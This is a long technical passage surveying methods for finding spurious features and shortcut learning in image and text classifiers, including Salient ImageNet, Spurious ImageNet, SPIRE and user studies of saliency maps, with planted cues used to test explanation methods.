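The wording of the question affected how workers labelled features. In an early trial, Singla and Feizi defined a spurious feature as one that could be removed without changing the label, and workers called a dog's limbs spurious because a dog without visible limbs is still recognisable. The final wording avoids this problem, but it treats only parts of the object as relevant, so a flame counts as spurious for "matchstick" although it is decent evidence of a match. Workers judged each feature as core or spurious for a particular class, so one neuron that probably responds to mountains is spurious for "alpine ibex" and core for "volcano".

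The first study covered 232 classes, chosen mostly because networks did especially well or badly on them. Of the 1,160 features, 160 were spurious, and they affected 93 classes. All five features were spurious for "space bar", "miniskirt" and "seat belt". Singla, Moayeri and Feizi (2022), in *Core Risk Minimization using Salient ImageNet*, extended the study to the other 768 classes. They report 630 spurious features out of 5,000, in 357 classes. (The counts for the two rounds, 160 and 468, add up to 628.)

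### What the votes cost and how far to trust them

Workers earned $0.10 per task and about $8 an hour on average, which implies 45 seconds per task. The design calls for five votes on each of 5,000 features, or 25,000 judgements, which would take an estimated 310 hours and cost about $2,500 before bonuses and marketplace fees. The published figures for the second round, 137 workers with about 140 tasks each, match the 19,200 judgements that the design requires. The figures for the first round, 205 workers with 5.66 tasks each, give only 1,160 of the 25,000 required.

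A 3–2 vote counts the same as a unanimous one. Since most features are core, even a low rate of wrong majorities can cause many core features to be labeled spurious. Suppose 500 of the 5,000 features are spurious and each worker independently answers correctly 80% of the time. A majority of five would then be right 94% of the time, but the study would label about 732 features spurious, of which about 261 would be core. If workers were right 90% of the time, only about 39 core features would be mislabeled. Extra votes help less when workers misread a confusing heatmap in the same way.

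The five-feature limit also leaves out spurious features. Singla and Feizi found more of them at ranks four and five than at higher ranks, and concluded that a thorough search might need to include lower-ranked features. They also warn that their approach may miss cues such as gender or race, which a heatmap can't highlight because they have no definite location in the image.

### Adding noise to the suspected region

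A spurious label means that workers thought the feature lay outside the object. It doesn't establish how much a model's accuracy depends on it. To measure this, Singla and Feizi took the 65 training images of the class with the highest activation of each feature. They used the neuron's activation map as a mask $m$, with values between 0 and 1, and added random noise $z$ where the mask was strong:

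$$x' = x+\sigma\,(z\odot m),\qquad \sigma=0.25.$$

If a model ignores the region, adding noise there should make little difference. Noise was chosen over blacking the region out because ImageNet models were not trained on pictures with black patches and might fail for that reason alone.

An ordinary ResNet-50 correctly classified 95.4% of the "drake" images. Adding noise to any one spurious region, such as the water, lowered its accuracy by at least 41.5 percentage points, compared with at most 4.6 points for any one core region, such as the bird's head. The network appears to recognise male ducks largely by their surroundings.

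This test depends on the mask covering the right feature. In the larger study, workers checked whether a feature's maps highlighted the same thing across a sample of its top 260 images. They confirmed this for 96.5% of the core features but only 86.8% of the spurious ones, so the masks are less reliable for the features that matter most here. The masks for spurious features also sometimes cover much of the object. Singla and colleagues therefore added noise everywhere outside the core region when they compared whole models. This avoids most of the overlap, but it can show only that a model uses the surroundings, not which part of them.

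They also tested single features on four ordinary models, separate from the robust network that supplied the features. The table shows how many percentage points accuracy fell for one background feature of each class. CLIP is a model trained to match pictures with captions, and ViT is a transformer.

| Class | ResNet-50 | EfficientNet-B7 | CLIP ViT-B/32 | ViT-B/32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loggerhead turtle | 73.8 | 35.4 | 53.8 | 30.8 |
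| Three-toed sloth | 64.6 | 24.6 | 67.7 | 4.6 |
| Mountain tent | 47.7 | 10.8 | 75.4 | 20.0 |
| Police van | 44.6 | 16.9 | 3.1 | 13.8 |

With noise on the background, CLIP recognised none of the 65 sloth pictures, but the noise made it miss only two of the police vans. The noise made the other transformer miss only three sloths. If one network uses a feature, it is therefore reasonable to suspect that another does too, but each model has to be tested separately. The workers wouldn't have been shown a shortcut that the robust network never learned.

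Some models simply cope better with noise, which makes it hard to compare the columns. For whole-model comparisons, Singla and colleagues measured the accuracy $A_c$ with noise outside the core region and $A_s$ with noise inside it. They divided the difference by the largest one possible for a model with the same average $\bar a$ of the two accuracies:

$$\mathrm{RCS}=\frac{A_c-A_s}{2\min(\bar a,\,1-\bar a)}.$$

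A higher value means the model relies more on the object. The ordinary ResNet-50 scored 84.5% and 57.6%, which gives 0.46, while CLIP ViT-B/32 scored 65.4% and 55.8%, which gives 0.12. Across 42 models, the convolutional networks averaged 0.41 and the transformers 0.23.

### Sorting images by how much of the cue they contain

Once people have marked a neuron as spurious, its activation can also help to build a curated split. In *Spuriosity Rankings*, Wang and Moayeri (2022) sort the images of each class by the activation of its spurious features and compare a model's accuracy at the two ends of the ranking. For drakes, the low end should contain birds away from water, which are too rare in a random held-out split. The images are unedited photographs, so a drop in accuracy can't come from added noise. But images at the two ends may also differ in other ways, such as how far away the bird is.

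Wang and Moayeri measured these gaps for 89 models and found that the models tended to have large gaps on the same classes. Someone checking a new model could therefore start with those classes, even if the models differ on particular features, as they do in the table above.

### Splitting the evidence for a class into components

A bird feeder is visible in about 15% of ImageNet's training pictures of hummingbirds, and part of one appears in another 15%, but Salient ImageNet reports no spurious feature for the class. Such a miss is likely because it chooses neurons by their average contribution to the class score. If a cue appears in a fraction $p$ of the images and adds $c$ to the score when present, its average contribution is $pc$. With $p=0.15$, the cue has to add almost seven times as much as a feature present in every picture to reach the same rank.

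Neuhaus, Augustin and colleagues (2022), in *Spurious Features Everywhere*, looked instead for what varies between the images of a class. Suppose that two neurons both respond to birds and to feeders. They add 3 and 1 points to the hummingbird score in a picture without a feeder, and 5 and 3 in a picture with one. If half the pictures have a feeder, the average contributions are 4 and 2, so both neurons are one point above average when there is a feeder and one point below when there isn't. Principal component analysis, a standard method for finding quantities that vary together, picks out this shared variation as a single component. The component adds 2 points to the average score of 6 when there is a feeder and subtracts 2 when there isn't, which gives the original totals of 8 and 4.

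In general, list what each neuron adds to the score of class $k$ for image $x$, subtract the class average from each entry, and call the result $u(x)$. Each component $l$ has a direction $v_l$, whose entries add up to $s_l$, and the score is

$$f_k(x)=\text{constant}+\sum_l \alpha_l(x),\qquad \alpha_l(x)=s_l\,\bigl(v_l\cdot u(x)\bigr).$$

The number $\alpha_l(x)$ is the component's contribution to that image's score. In the example, $v=(1,1)/\sqrt2$, so $s=\sqrt2$. A picture with a feeder has $u=(1,1)$, which gives $\alpha=\sqrt2\times\sqrt2=2$.

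Neuhaus and colleagues also used a robust ResNet-50. For each of the 128 components with the most variation in a class, they started from a plain grey image and changed it to increase the component's contribution. They kept the ten components whose generated images the network assigned to the class with the highest confidence. If a generated image shows a feeder but no bird, and the network classifies it as a hummingbird with high confidence, the feeder alone is probably enough to produce that classification.

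One machine learning researcher then looked at the ten generated images for each class, the five training images in which each component was strongest, and heatmaps for all of these images. The researcher marked a component as spurious if the generated image mainly showed something other than the class object, all five training images contained that thing, and the heatmaps mostly highlighted areas outside the class object. A second person checked the marked components and removed 15.

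| | Salient ImageNet, all classes | Neuhaus and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Features shown per class | 5 | 10 |
| Features judged | 5,000 | 10,000 |
| Who judged them | Five crowd workers each | One researcher, with a second person checking the 337 marked |
| Time | About 310 hours (estimate) | About 13 hours, plus the second check |
| Spurious features | 630 | 322 |
| Classes affected | 357 | 233 |

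The researcher spent about 45 seconds on a whole class, as long as a crowd worker spent on a single feature. The workers must have been slower partly because they wrote out their reasons. The second check could only remove false alarms, because nobody looked again at the 9,663 components that the researcher had passed over in a few seconds each.

Salient ImageNet's workers marked anything outside the object, while Neuhaus and colleagues looked only for cues strong enough to trigger the class by themselves, so Salient ImageNet's higher count doesn't mean that it was more thorough. For a fairer comparison, Neuhaus and colleagues applied their method to Singla and Feizi's network and looked at only the top five components. These were more varied than the top five neurons, and for hummingbirds they included the feeder.

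Searching for variation, however, misses cues that appear in every image. A cue that appears in a fraction $p$ of the images and adds $c$ each time has a variance of $p(1-p)c^2$, which is zero when $p = 1$. If every hummingbird photograph had the same watermark, its contribution would be constant and no component would show it. Ranking neurons by their average contribution would be more likely to find the watermark but less likely to find the feeder.

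### Test images that show only the cue

Inspection had suggested that a feeder alone makes a model predict "hummingbird". Neuhaus and colleagues tested this on real photographs of feeders without hummingbirds. ImageNet's test set is unlikely to expose the problem, because every image in it belongs to one of the thousand classes and a feeder on its own belongs to none.

To find the photographs, they ranked the nine million pictures in another collection, OpenImages, by how much each component contributed to the score, and then looked through the top-ranked pictures for each component. Two people had to agree that a picture contained the cue and not the class object. The resulting test set, Spurious ImageNet, has 75 images for each of 100 cues, including graffiti for "freight car" and eucalyptus leaves for "koala". Salient ImageNet reports no spurious feature for 46 of those 100 classes. In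 some pictures, models followed the cue even though another ImageNet class was present, labelling bees on a feeder as hummingbirds.

Neuhaus and colleagues scored models by comparing these pictures with ImageNet's validation images of the same class. Their measure, the AUC, is the probability that a randomly chosen picture of a hummingbird gets a higher hummingbird score than a randomly chosen picture showing only a feeder. A model that ignores the feeder should score close to 1. The table gives the average AUC over the 100 classes for a few of the models.

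| Model | Training data | ImageNet accuracy | Average AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robust ResNet-50 (the inspected model) | ImageNet | 57.4% | 0.630 |
| ResNet-101 | ImageNet | 82.8% | 0.748 |
| ViT-B/16 | ImageNet | 81.1% | 0.850 |
| ResNet-50 | ImageNet | 81.2% | 0.851 |
| ViT-B/16 | ImageNet-21k, then ImageNet | 86.0% | 0.917 |
| EVA-G/14 CLIP | Larger collections, then ImageNet | 89.8% | 0.919 |

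The cues were found in the robust network, which was also the most affected, but every ordinary model in the table used them to some extent. Accuracy is a poor guide to this reliance, since ResNet-101 is more accurate than ResNet-50 but scores much worse here. Models first trained on ImageNet-21k, a larger version with many more classes, generally did better. Neuhaus and colleagues had expected this because the larger set has separate classes for bird feeders, flags and eucalyptus. However, these models were still strongly affected for "flagpole" and "bookshop".

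The test set exaggerates how often the cue alone misleads a model, because it includes only images that at least two of four particular classifiers had already got wrong. The scores are therefore better for comparing models than for predicting error rates, and they are biased against those four. The models tested also date from about 2023 or earlier. The 2025 SpurLens experiments on Waterbirds suggest that backgrounds can mislead newer multimodal models too, but they tested different cues, so they don't establish whether newer models still mistake a feeder for a hummingbird.

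Neuhaus and colleagues also changed the robust network so that the spurious components could no longer raise a class's score. Its average AUC rose from 0.630 to 0.763, further evidence that the components had been causing the errors. Its ImageNet accuracy fell by 0.6 points. They attribute several of the new errors to classes such as "puck", where the object is often outside the cropped test picture and the network had been right on the ordinary test set only because of the surroundings.

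### Removing people from pictures of tennis rackets

When a dataset includes outlines of the objects in each picture, a program can hide the objects one at a time and record which predictions change. Plumb, Ribeiro and Talwalkar (2021) call their version of this method SPIRE in *Finding and Fixing Spurious Patterns with Explanations*. They trained a ResNet-18 to identify the objects in pictures from COCO, a collection of everyday scenes with outlined objects.

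The network detected 86.6% of tennis rackets in pictures with a person but only 41.2% in pictures without one. About 99% of COCO's racket pictures include a person, so few ordinary test images would reveal this. The gap alone doesn't prove that the network uses the person, because a racket without a player may also be smaller or half hidden in a bag. SPIRE therefore makes counterfactual pairs. It covers the person with a grey box in pictures that have both a racket and a person, and checks whether the "tennis racket" prediction changes. It changed in 63% of cases, although the racket was still there.

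Adding an object, rather than removing one, tests whether that object is enough to trigger an answer. If the network detects a racket after a person is pasted into a street scene, the person is enough. SPIRE removes objects to find shortcuts, and adds them only when creating extra training images to correct those shortcuts.

A grey box can also cause a false alarm, for instance by hiding the hand on the grip or by looking unlike anything in the training data, so Plumb and colleagues also compared accuracies on unedited pictures. Where COCO had too few, they collected more through Google Images to reach at least 30 of each kind. With 30 pictures, the standard error is about 9 points, small compared with the 45-point gap for rackets.

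They also show a picture of a person and a racket whose saliency map could have led a reader to think the network wasn't using the person. But the network no longer detected the racket when they removed the person, and it still detected a racket when they removed only the racket.

Nobody had to suspect people and rackets beforehand. SPIRE tried every pair of object types that appeared together in at least 25 training pictures, about 2,700 pairs in all. It found 29 in which removing the second object changed the prediction for the first at least 40% of the time. People then had to judge only whether those patterns were spurious. Some of them are in the table:

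| Object to detect | Cue | Pictures with the cue, all of COCO | Pictures with the cue, among those with the object |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tennis racket | Person | 54% | 99% |
| Fork | Dining table | 10% | 76% |
| Frisbee | Dog | 4% | 24% |
| Toothbrush | Person | 54% | 54% |
| Tie | Cat | 4% | 1% |

The network had learned to treat a cat as evidence against a tie. The toothbrush result is more surprising, because people are no more common in pictures with toothbrushes than in the rest of COCO, yet removing the people often changed the prediction. Counting which objects appear together would have missed this pattern and also raised false alarms. When Plumb and colleagues built small training sets with artificially strong correlations, 5 of the 13 pairs they tried caused little or no loss of accuracy, even when the two objects almost always appeared together.

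SPIRE can only find shortcuts that involve things annotators have outlined, such as the people and dogs in COCO. Nobody outlined the copyright tags or padded borders in PASCAL VOC, so SPIRE would have missed both of the shortcuts that Lapuschkin and colleagues found there. Outlining objects by hand in more than a million ImageNet pictures would take far more work than the 25,000 judgements behind Salient ImageNet.

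Plumb and colleagues tried two substitutes for outlines that took less work. For the tennis rackets, they used only a yes-or-no label for whether each picture contained a person, and removed the person from the network's internal representation instead of from the picture. For photographs of skin lesions, some of which had brightly coloured stickers next to the lesion, they located the stickers by automatically grouping similar image patches. Both helped correct the model, but only because someone already knew to look for people or stickers.

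## Planted shortcuts and users who were not told what to look for

Someone discovered the copyright tag in the horse pictures by reading a few saliency maps and noticing a bright corner. But when a person reads the maps, sees nothing wrong and approves a model that relies on a shortcut, the mistake goes unrecorded. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) created this situation on purpose in *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*. In their example, an engineer has to approve a model for detecting knee arthritis that relies on a hospital tag in the X-rays, and she doesn't know the tag exists.

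### Three cues and a score for reliance

Adebayo and colleagues planted three cues: a small hospital tag reading "MGH", a pattern of vertical stripes, and a blurred background. A person can easily see the tag and the stripes, but the researchers call the blur non-visible. They paired each cue with a single class in the training data. In the bone-age task, for example, the tag appeared on images of the hands of children before puberty.

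The three tasks were sorting X-rays of hands into five stages of bone development, grading arthritis in X-rays of knees, and telling ten breeds of dog apart. The models were a six-layer convolutional network and a ResNet-50, both ordinary image classifiers for their time. The results may not apply to the larger multimodal models that followed.

Planting a cue doesn't guarantee that a model will use it, as Plumb and colleagues found with their small training sets. Adebayo and colleagues therefore measured reliance with what they call a spurious score. Take an image $x$ that lacks the cue and that the model does not assign to the cue's class $j$, then add the cue. The score is the probability that the prediction changes to $j$:

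$$\mathrm{SC}=\Pr\bigl[f(x_{\text{with cue}})=j\ \big|\ f(x)\neq j\bigr].$$

If a model places 160 untagged hands outside the pre-puberty class, and adding the tag moves 140 of them into that class, the score is 140/160, or 0.875. A model counted as relying on the shortcut if it scored above 0.85, and as clean if it scored below 0.1 for every cue and every class. The comparison excluded models in between, which follow the cue only some of the time, although models may well follow accidental shortcuts in this way.

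The score comes from a test with counterfactual pairs. The researchers could run it because they had made the cue themselves, which the engineer can't do.

### How the explanation methods work

The simplest explanation in the study was the gradient map, which tends to be speckled. SmoothGrad reduces the speckle by adding random noise $n_i$ to the image, computing a gradient map, and averaging the maps of many noisy copies (here $N=50$):

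$$M(x)=\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\nabla_x F(x+n_i).$$

Bright spots that depend on the exact pixel values tend to cancel out, while regions that matter in every copy stay bright.

Integrated gradients deals with a different weakness. Suppose that a score rises in step with a pixel's brightness until the brightness reaches 1, and then stays flat. At a brightness of 2 the gradient is zero, although the pixel supplies the whole score. Integrated gradients adds up the gradients along a path from a baseline image $\bar x$, in this study a black one, to the actual image:

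$$M(x)=(x-\bar x)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F\bigl(\bar x+\alpha(x-\bar x)\bigr)}{\partial x}\,d\alpha .$$

For this pixel the gradient is 1 along the first half of the path and 0 along the second, so the result is 2 × ½ = 1, the pixel's full contribution. A black pixel always gets zero, even if the model uses it, because it matches the baseline.

Guided backpropagation differs from ordinary backpropagation in that it discards every negative gradient on the way back through the network. Most units in these networks pass on a positive input and output zero otherwise, and both methods stop the gradient at units that output zero. Guided backpropagation's maps look sharper, but Adebayo and colleagues cite earlier findings that maps of this type hardly depend on the network's higher layers.

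TCAV, a concept activation method, tests whether a class score is sensitive to a property that the user names. To test for a hospital tag, the user collects images with tags and trains a linear classifier to separate them from other images by the network's internal activations, which gives a direction that represents "tag". TCAV then checks whether moving an image's activations in that direction would raise the class score. For the bone-age task, the concepts were six parts of the hand and wrist that radiologists inspect, with 325 images for each, and a radiologist had to mark them.

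Influence functions point to training images instead of pixels. They estimate how much the error on a test image $x_t$ would change if a training image $x_i$ had counted for more during training:

$$I(x_t,x_i)=-\nabla_\theta \ell(x_t)^{\top}H^{-1}\nabla_\theta \ell(x_i),$$

where $\ell$ is the error, $\theta$ the model's parameters and $H$ the matrix of second derivatives of the training error. If the most influential training images for a tagged hand all have tags, a reader may suspect the tag. Such estimates can be inaccurate for deep networks, so Adebayo and colleagues computed them on simpler linear models that they had trained to imitate the networks.

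### What the maps look like with and without the cue

The study has a measure for each of three situations, plus a variant of the last. All of them compare explanations for similarity.

| Measure | Explanation | Compared with | A high value means |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known signal (K-SSD) | Shortcut model, image with the cue | A map that marks only the cue | The method shows a known cue |
| Cause for concern (CCM) | Shortcut model, image without the cue | Clean model, same image | Nothing looks wrong unless the cue is in the picture |
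| False alarm (FAM) | Clean model, image with the cue | Shortcut model, same image | A clean model looks like a shortcut model |
| False alarm, ground truth (FAM-GT) | Clean model, image with the cue | A map that marks only the cue | A clean model appears to use the cue |

For saliency maps, the similarity is the structural similarity index, which is 1 for identical images. Adebayo and colleagues interpret 0.2 to 0.4 as weak similarity, 0.5 to 0.7 as moderate and anything above 0.75 as high. The bone-age results were:

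| Cue and measure | Gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated gradients | Guided backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tag, known signal | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.81 |
| Tag, cause for concern | 0.37 | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.75 |
| Tag, false alarm | 0.51 | 0.55 | 0.53 | 0.68 |
| Tag, false alarm (ground truth) | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.46 | 0.61 |
| Blur, known signal | 0.21 | 0.20 | 0.19 | 0.13 |
| Blur, cause for concern | 0.28 | 0.29 | 0.24 | 0.64 |
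| Blur, false alarm | 0.48 | 0.49 | 0.47 | 0.51 |

All four methods mark the tag reasonably well when it is in the image, with guided backpropagation doing best, but none marks the blurred background. A user who suspects a tag will therefore probably find it by looking at tagged images, but may miss blur even when they suspect it and look at blurred images.

The cause-for-concern row for the tag is harder to interpret. Three of its four values lie between 0.35 and 0.39, which is weak similarity by the standard Adebayo and colleagues use. So the shortcut model's maps differ from the clean model's, even on images without a tag. Adebayo and colleagues nevertheless conclude from this row that the maps don't indicate a shortcut when the reader doesn't know the cue.

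The engineer can't use this difference because she has only one of the two models, and she can't tell from a single map whether a clean model would have produced a different one. If she had a model she knew was clean, she would deploy it instead. Even with both sets of maps, she couldn't be sure that the shortcut caused the difference, since two clean models trained from different random starting points may also produce different maps. The study's tables don't include the similarity for such a pair, so they don't show how much of the difference comes from the shortcut. Guided backpropagation produces much the same maps for both models, so it leaves little difference to interpret.

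TCAV detected the tag and the stripes when they were among the concepts tested, but not the blur. When Adebayo and colleagues compared only the scores of the ordinary concepts, they found no significant difference between shortcut models and clean ones. A related method, ACE, cuts the images into segments and uses those, so users don't need to name concepts. Its segmentation isolated the tag in only a quarter of the images they tried, and it failed with the stripes and the blur.

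Influence functions returned more training images with the cue when the test image had it too. But users may also judge a model by how many of its influential images belong to the test image's class, and this share was higher for models that relied on a shortcut. A user who didn't know about the cue could therefore trust the worse model more.

### False alarms from bright watermarks

In the ground-truth false-alarm row, the clean model's gradient map for pictures with a tag had a similarity of 0.56 to a map of the tag alone, not far below the shortcut model's 0.65. In the dog-breed task, the clean model scored higher than the shortcut model, at 0.76 against 0.71. Seeing the tag highlighted therefore gave readers no good reason to conclude that the model used it.

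Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026), in *Feature salience*, investigated this with pictures of cats and dogs. In one training set, 80% of the dog pictures and 20% of the cat pictures had a translucent watermark over part of the image. In another, half of the pictures of each animal had the watermark, so it was unrelated to the label. A third set had no watermarks. They trained 25 networks on each kind of data and applied five saliency methods, including integrated gradients and the two variants of LRP with the settings that Lapuschkin and colleagues had used on the horses.

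A curated test split, with the watermark equally common in both classes, showed that the networks trained on the 80/20 data had learned the shortcut. Their AUC was 0.79 on this split and 0.92 on test data with the same correlation as their training data. Networks trained on the balanced data scored 0.89 on both test sets.

All five methods highlighted the watermark in all three kinds of network, including those trained without watermarks. Whether the test picture had a watermark explained more than 45% of the variation in how much importance the maps gave that area, while the watermark's role in training explained at most 3%. The maps also resembled the output of an edge-detection filter, which doesn't use any information from the model.

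Some of the importance assigned to the watermark in the balanced case may be legitimate, because a network can use the watermark's presence to correct for the part of the animal it covers. This doesn't explain the importance assigned to it in networks trained without watermarks. Clark and colleagues also ignored the sign of the importance scores, so a method would have scored no better for distinguishing evidence for "dog" from evidence against it.

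Their result limits what the horse maps can prove. A bright copyright tag in a single map is a reason to test whether the model relies on the tag, but editing the pictures established the shortcut.

### Two hundred users

Similarity scores don't measure what people would notice, so Adebayo and colleagues also ran a study with 200 participants. Thirty were machine learning researchers, 21 were practitioners, 50 reported major familiarity with the subject, and the other 99 had limited familiarity or none. About half had trained a model before.

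The participants reviewed dog-breed classifiers and rated how likely they were to recommend each for deployment, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). They saw SmoothGrad maps, TCAV scores or influential training images, while a control condition showed only the model's predictions. The researchers warned a randomly chosen group that the models might rely on spurious signals and told the rest nothing. These are the median ratings:

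| Explanation | Clean model, no warning | Clean model, warning | Shortcut model, no warning | Shortcut model, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad | 4* | 4* | 3* | 3 |
| TCAV | 4* | 3 | 3* | 2* |
| Influence functions | 3* | 3 | 3* | 3 |
| Control | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |

Users conclusively rejected the shortcut models only when they had been warned and had TCAV. Warned users who saw SmoothGrad maps gave the shortcut model a median rating of 3, even though these maps can mark a visible cue.

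The stars mark statistically significant results, apparently from comparing each explanation's mean rating with the control's. All three explanations have a star for the shortcut model without a warning, so they lowered people's ratings. But a rating of 3 is the middle of the scale and wouldn't stop a deployment. Influence functions also lowered the median to 3 for the clean model, which suggests that they made people more doubtful in general. SmoothGrad has a star for the clean model even though its median rating was 4, the same as the control group's.

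SmoothGrad and TCAV look slightly better. Among users who weren't warned, the median rating with each method fell from 4 for the clean model to 3 for the shortcut model, while the control group's median was 4 for both models. Some users may have noticed something. Checking this would require testing the difference between the two models within each method, which the significance stars don't cover, and counting how many users gave the cue as their reason.

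TCAV's success with warned users also depends on someone having already thought of tags and collected images of them, because it can't test for a tag without those images.

Other user studies help explain these ratings. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) describes an online experiment with 1,150 participants. The experiment included a biased classifier of wolves and huskies. One group saw explanations, another saw none, and a third saw maps computed from the picture alone, to check whether people pay more attention when given any map. Adebayo and colleagues had no such third group, so their study can't separate the effect of what the maps revealed from the effect of having a map.

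People may also not look closely at explanations. *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025) found that participants often did not read the explanations in detail. The researchers had assumed that participants would examine every explanation with equal care and so be able to spot bias in the system.

In the user study of *Debugging Concept Bottleneck Models through Removal and Retraining* (2025), the instructions explained shortcut learning with the example of wolves on snow, then asked participants to mark concepts that did not focus on the right object. The study therefore measures how well people can sort suspicious concepts once they know some are there, but not whether they would have become suspicious on their own.

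### A classifier that reads the explanations

Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022), in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, replied that explanations may contain evidence of a shortcut even when people can't see it. They replaced the human reader with a second classifier, which takes an explanation and predicts whether the model being explained relies on a shortcut.

For each planted cue they trained 100 models with the shortcut and 100 without. Explanations from 70 models of each kind served to train the classifier, and those from the other 30 of each kind served to test it. The divergence score is the classifier's accuracy, so 50% means that it found nothing useful. The idea comes from information theory: the average error of a perfect classifier, in bits, would be

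$$1-D_{\mathrm{JS}},$$

where $D_{\mathrm{JS}}$, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, is 0 if the two kinds of model produce the same explanations and 1 if their explanations never overlap. Real classifiers weren't good enough for this estimate, so the researchers used accuracy.

They also objected to the similarity measures. In a toy example, maps of pure noise scored 0.965 on the known-signal measure, compared with 1.000 for ideal maps. Adebayo and colleagues had reported a similarity close to zero for two random images, so values of this index seem to depend heavily on how the maps are prepared. A classifier's accuracy, by contrast, has a fixed baseline and is comparable across types of explanation.

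The experiments used two sets of simple computer-generated shapes, with a small square, a stripe or random noise over the whole image as the cue. The table shows the classifier's accuracy:

| Explanation | Shapes | Square | Stripe | Noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | Flat (dSprites) | 79.9% | 83.1% | 71.7% |
| Integrated gradients | 3D (3dshapes) | 100% | 99.6% | 98.7% |
| Influential examples | Flat | 88.7% | 88.1% | 79.5% |
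| Influential examples | 3D | 67.5% | 86.7% | 70.3% |
| Extracted concepts | Flat | 71.5% | 70.7% | 74.4% |
| Extracted concepts | 3D | 59.5% | 72.0% | 56.9% |

On the 3D shapes, the maps revealed the shortcut with at least 98.4% accuracy, even for images that lacked the cue and belonged to unrelated classes. Cardozo and colleagues say that these maps contain no obvious signal that a person could use.

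This is good evidence that the weak similarities in Adebayo and colleagues' cause-for-concern row could contain real information about the shortcut, but it doesn't help the engineer much. The classifier learned from 140 models with known answers, and she has only one model, with no known answer. The classifier's makers also had to know the cue to plant it in half of those models, so the shortcut was unknown only in the sense that nobody described it to the classifier.

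The gap would be smaller if a classifier trained on one cue could detect another. A developer could then plant square and stripe shortcuts in copies of a model, train the classifier on their saliency maps, and apply it to the real model to look for a shortcut nobody had thought of. The published experiments train and test the classifier on the same cue, so they don't show whether this would work. Even if it did, the developer would have to train a couple of hundred models, and the classifier would detect that something was wrong without identifying the shortcut.

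### Planted words and reassigned labels

Whether a method finds even a known cue depends on details that a user may not think about. *Will You Find These Shortcuts?* (Bastings, Ebert and colleagues, 2021) gives an example from a film-review classifier. For the same sentence and model, one method ranked the word "eastwood" most important, two ranked it least important and another put it in the middle. A developer who wondered whether the model relied on actors' names could have concluded that it did or that it didn't, depending on the method used.

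The researchers planted invented words in three collections of text. In the simplest case, one word indicated the label. In another, the label depended on the order of two words, neither of which was informative alone. To check that a model had learned the shortcut, they tested it on texts whose labels followed the planted words. Models trained with the shortcut got at least 99.7% right, and models trained on the original texts got 50%.

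The next table shows how many of the top-ranked words in short film reviews were planted. BERT, a transformer, and LSTM, an older type of network that processes text word by word, were both in common use at the time.

| Method | BERT, one word | BERT, ordered pair | LSTM, one word | LSTM, ordered pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient, length | 99% | 100% | 95% | 51% |
| Gradient, mean | 41% | 42% | 28% | 28% |
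| Gradient × input | 29% | 31% | 100% | 92% |
| Integrated gradients, zero baseline | 29% | 31% | 100% | 83% |
| LIME | 98% | 77% | 100% | 85% |

LIME hides random sets of words and fits a simple linear model to the changes in the prediction. The first two rows use the same gradients. A network represents each word as a list of numbers, so the gradient for a word is also a list, which the user has to reduce to one score. Using the gradient's vector length as the score finds nearly all the planted words in BERT. Using the mean of its entries finds fewer than half, presumably because positive and negative entries cancel. The best choice for BERT finds only one word of the ordered pair in the LSTM.

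Bastings and colleagues computed these results from a single training run per model, so small differences mean little, but differences of 70 points are hard to dismiss. A developer who picked gradient × input because it had worked on an LSTM would have missed most of the planted words in BERT.

In *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?*, Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2021) forced an image model to use a planted cue. They took photographs of two similar bird species and reassigned the labels at random, so the birds themselves could not predict the labels. Then they altered the pictures that had one of the two labels by adding a watermark or noise, or by changing the blur, brightness or hue. If each original label is kept with probability $r$, a model's expected accuracy without the cue cannot exceed $\max(r,1-r)$. With $r=0.5$ this limit is 50%, so a model with 95% accuracy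 has to be using the cue.

This strictness avoids a problem in earlier tests, where a cue and the real object both predicted the label. A model could use either or both, so nobody could say what the correct map would be. The same problem partly affects Adebayo and colleagues' known-signal measure. A high spurious score shows that adding the tag to a hand X-ray overrides the rest of the image, but the model may still use the bones when they agree with the tag, so a map that marks both isn't necessarily wrong.

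Seventy of Zhou and colleagues' 100 models exceeded 95% accuracy. None of the five saliency methods consistently placed all the importance on the altered area, as an ideal map would. The best, SHAP, placed an average of 69% of the importance there when the altered area covered 40% of the picture. For most methods and cues, the share of importance on the altered area hardly rose as a model learned to rely on the cue during training.

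The maps often detected the presence of a watermark better than its absence. If only one class has watermarks, a missing watermark is also evidence of class, but there is nothing at that spot to highlight. Google PAIR's *Searching for Unintended Biases With Saliency* (2022) shows this effect in a model trained on images in which half the cats had watermarks. The model mistook many cats without watermarks for dogs, and very few of the maps for those images highlighted where the watermark would have been. Another model in the same article relied on the animal's colour, but its maps covered the face and body, the areas a reader would hope the model was using.

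Zhou and colleagues recommend a dry run before analysing the real model. The developer trains a model that is certain to use a particular cue and checks whether the chosen method reveals it. This requires an extra training run for each type of cue and would have exposed the bad settings in the table above, but it only covers the types of cue that the developer thinks of planting.

### Newer methods that summarise or name cues

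Several recent methods are designed to reduce how much users have to notice for themselves. *Aggregating Local Saliency Maps for Semi-Global Explainable Image Classification* (2025) adds up saliency within meaningful segments of each image, such as objects, and collects the totals in a table. In tests on ImageNet pictures with added cues, this exposed shortcuts that appeared in few images and hardly affected accuracy. As with SPIRE, the cue has to coincide with a segment.

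*Hide and Seek* (2026) planted a shortcut at eleven strengths, from 0% to 100%. As the models relied more on the shortcut, the importance its method assigned to real concepts fell. This importance correlated with accuracy on clean images at 0.85 on CelebA and 0.82 on a version of COCO. None of three variants of an older concept method tracked reliance on the shortcut in both datasets. Developers can detect the decline without naming the shortcut, but only by comparing models, so a developer with one model faces the same difficulty as the engineer with one set of maps.

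*Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) still describes detecting spurious correlations as a significant challenge for current methods, including sparse autoencoders. These break a network's activity into separate features and have helped mainly when the spurious feature was simple.

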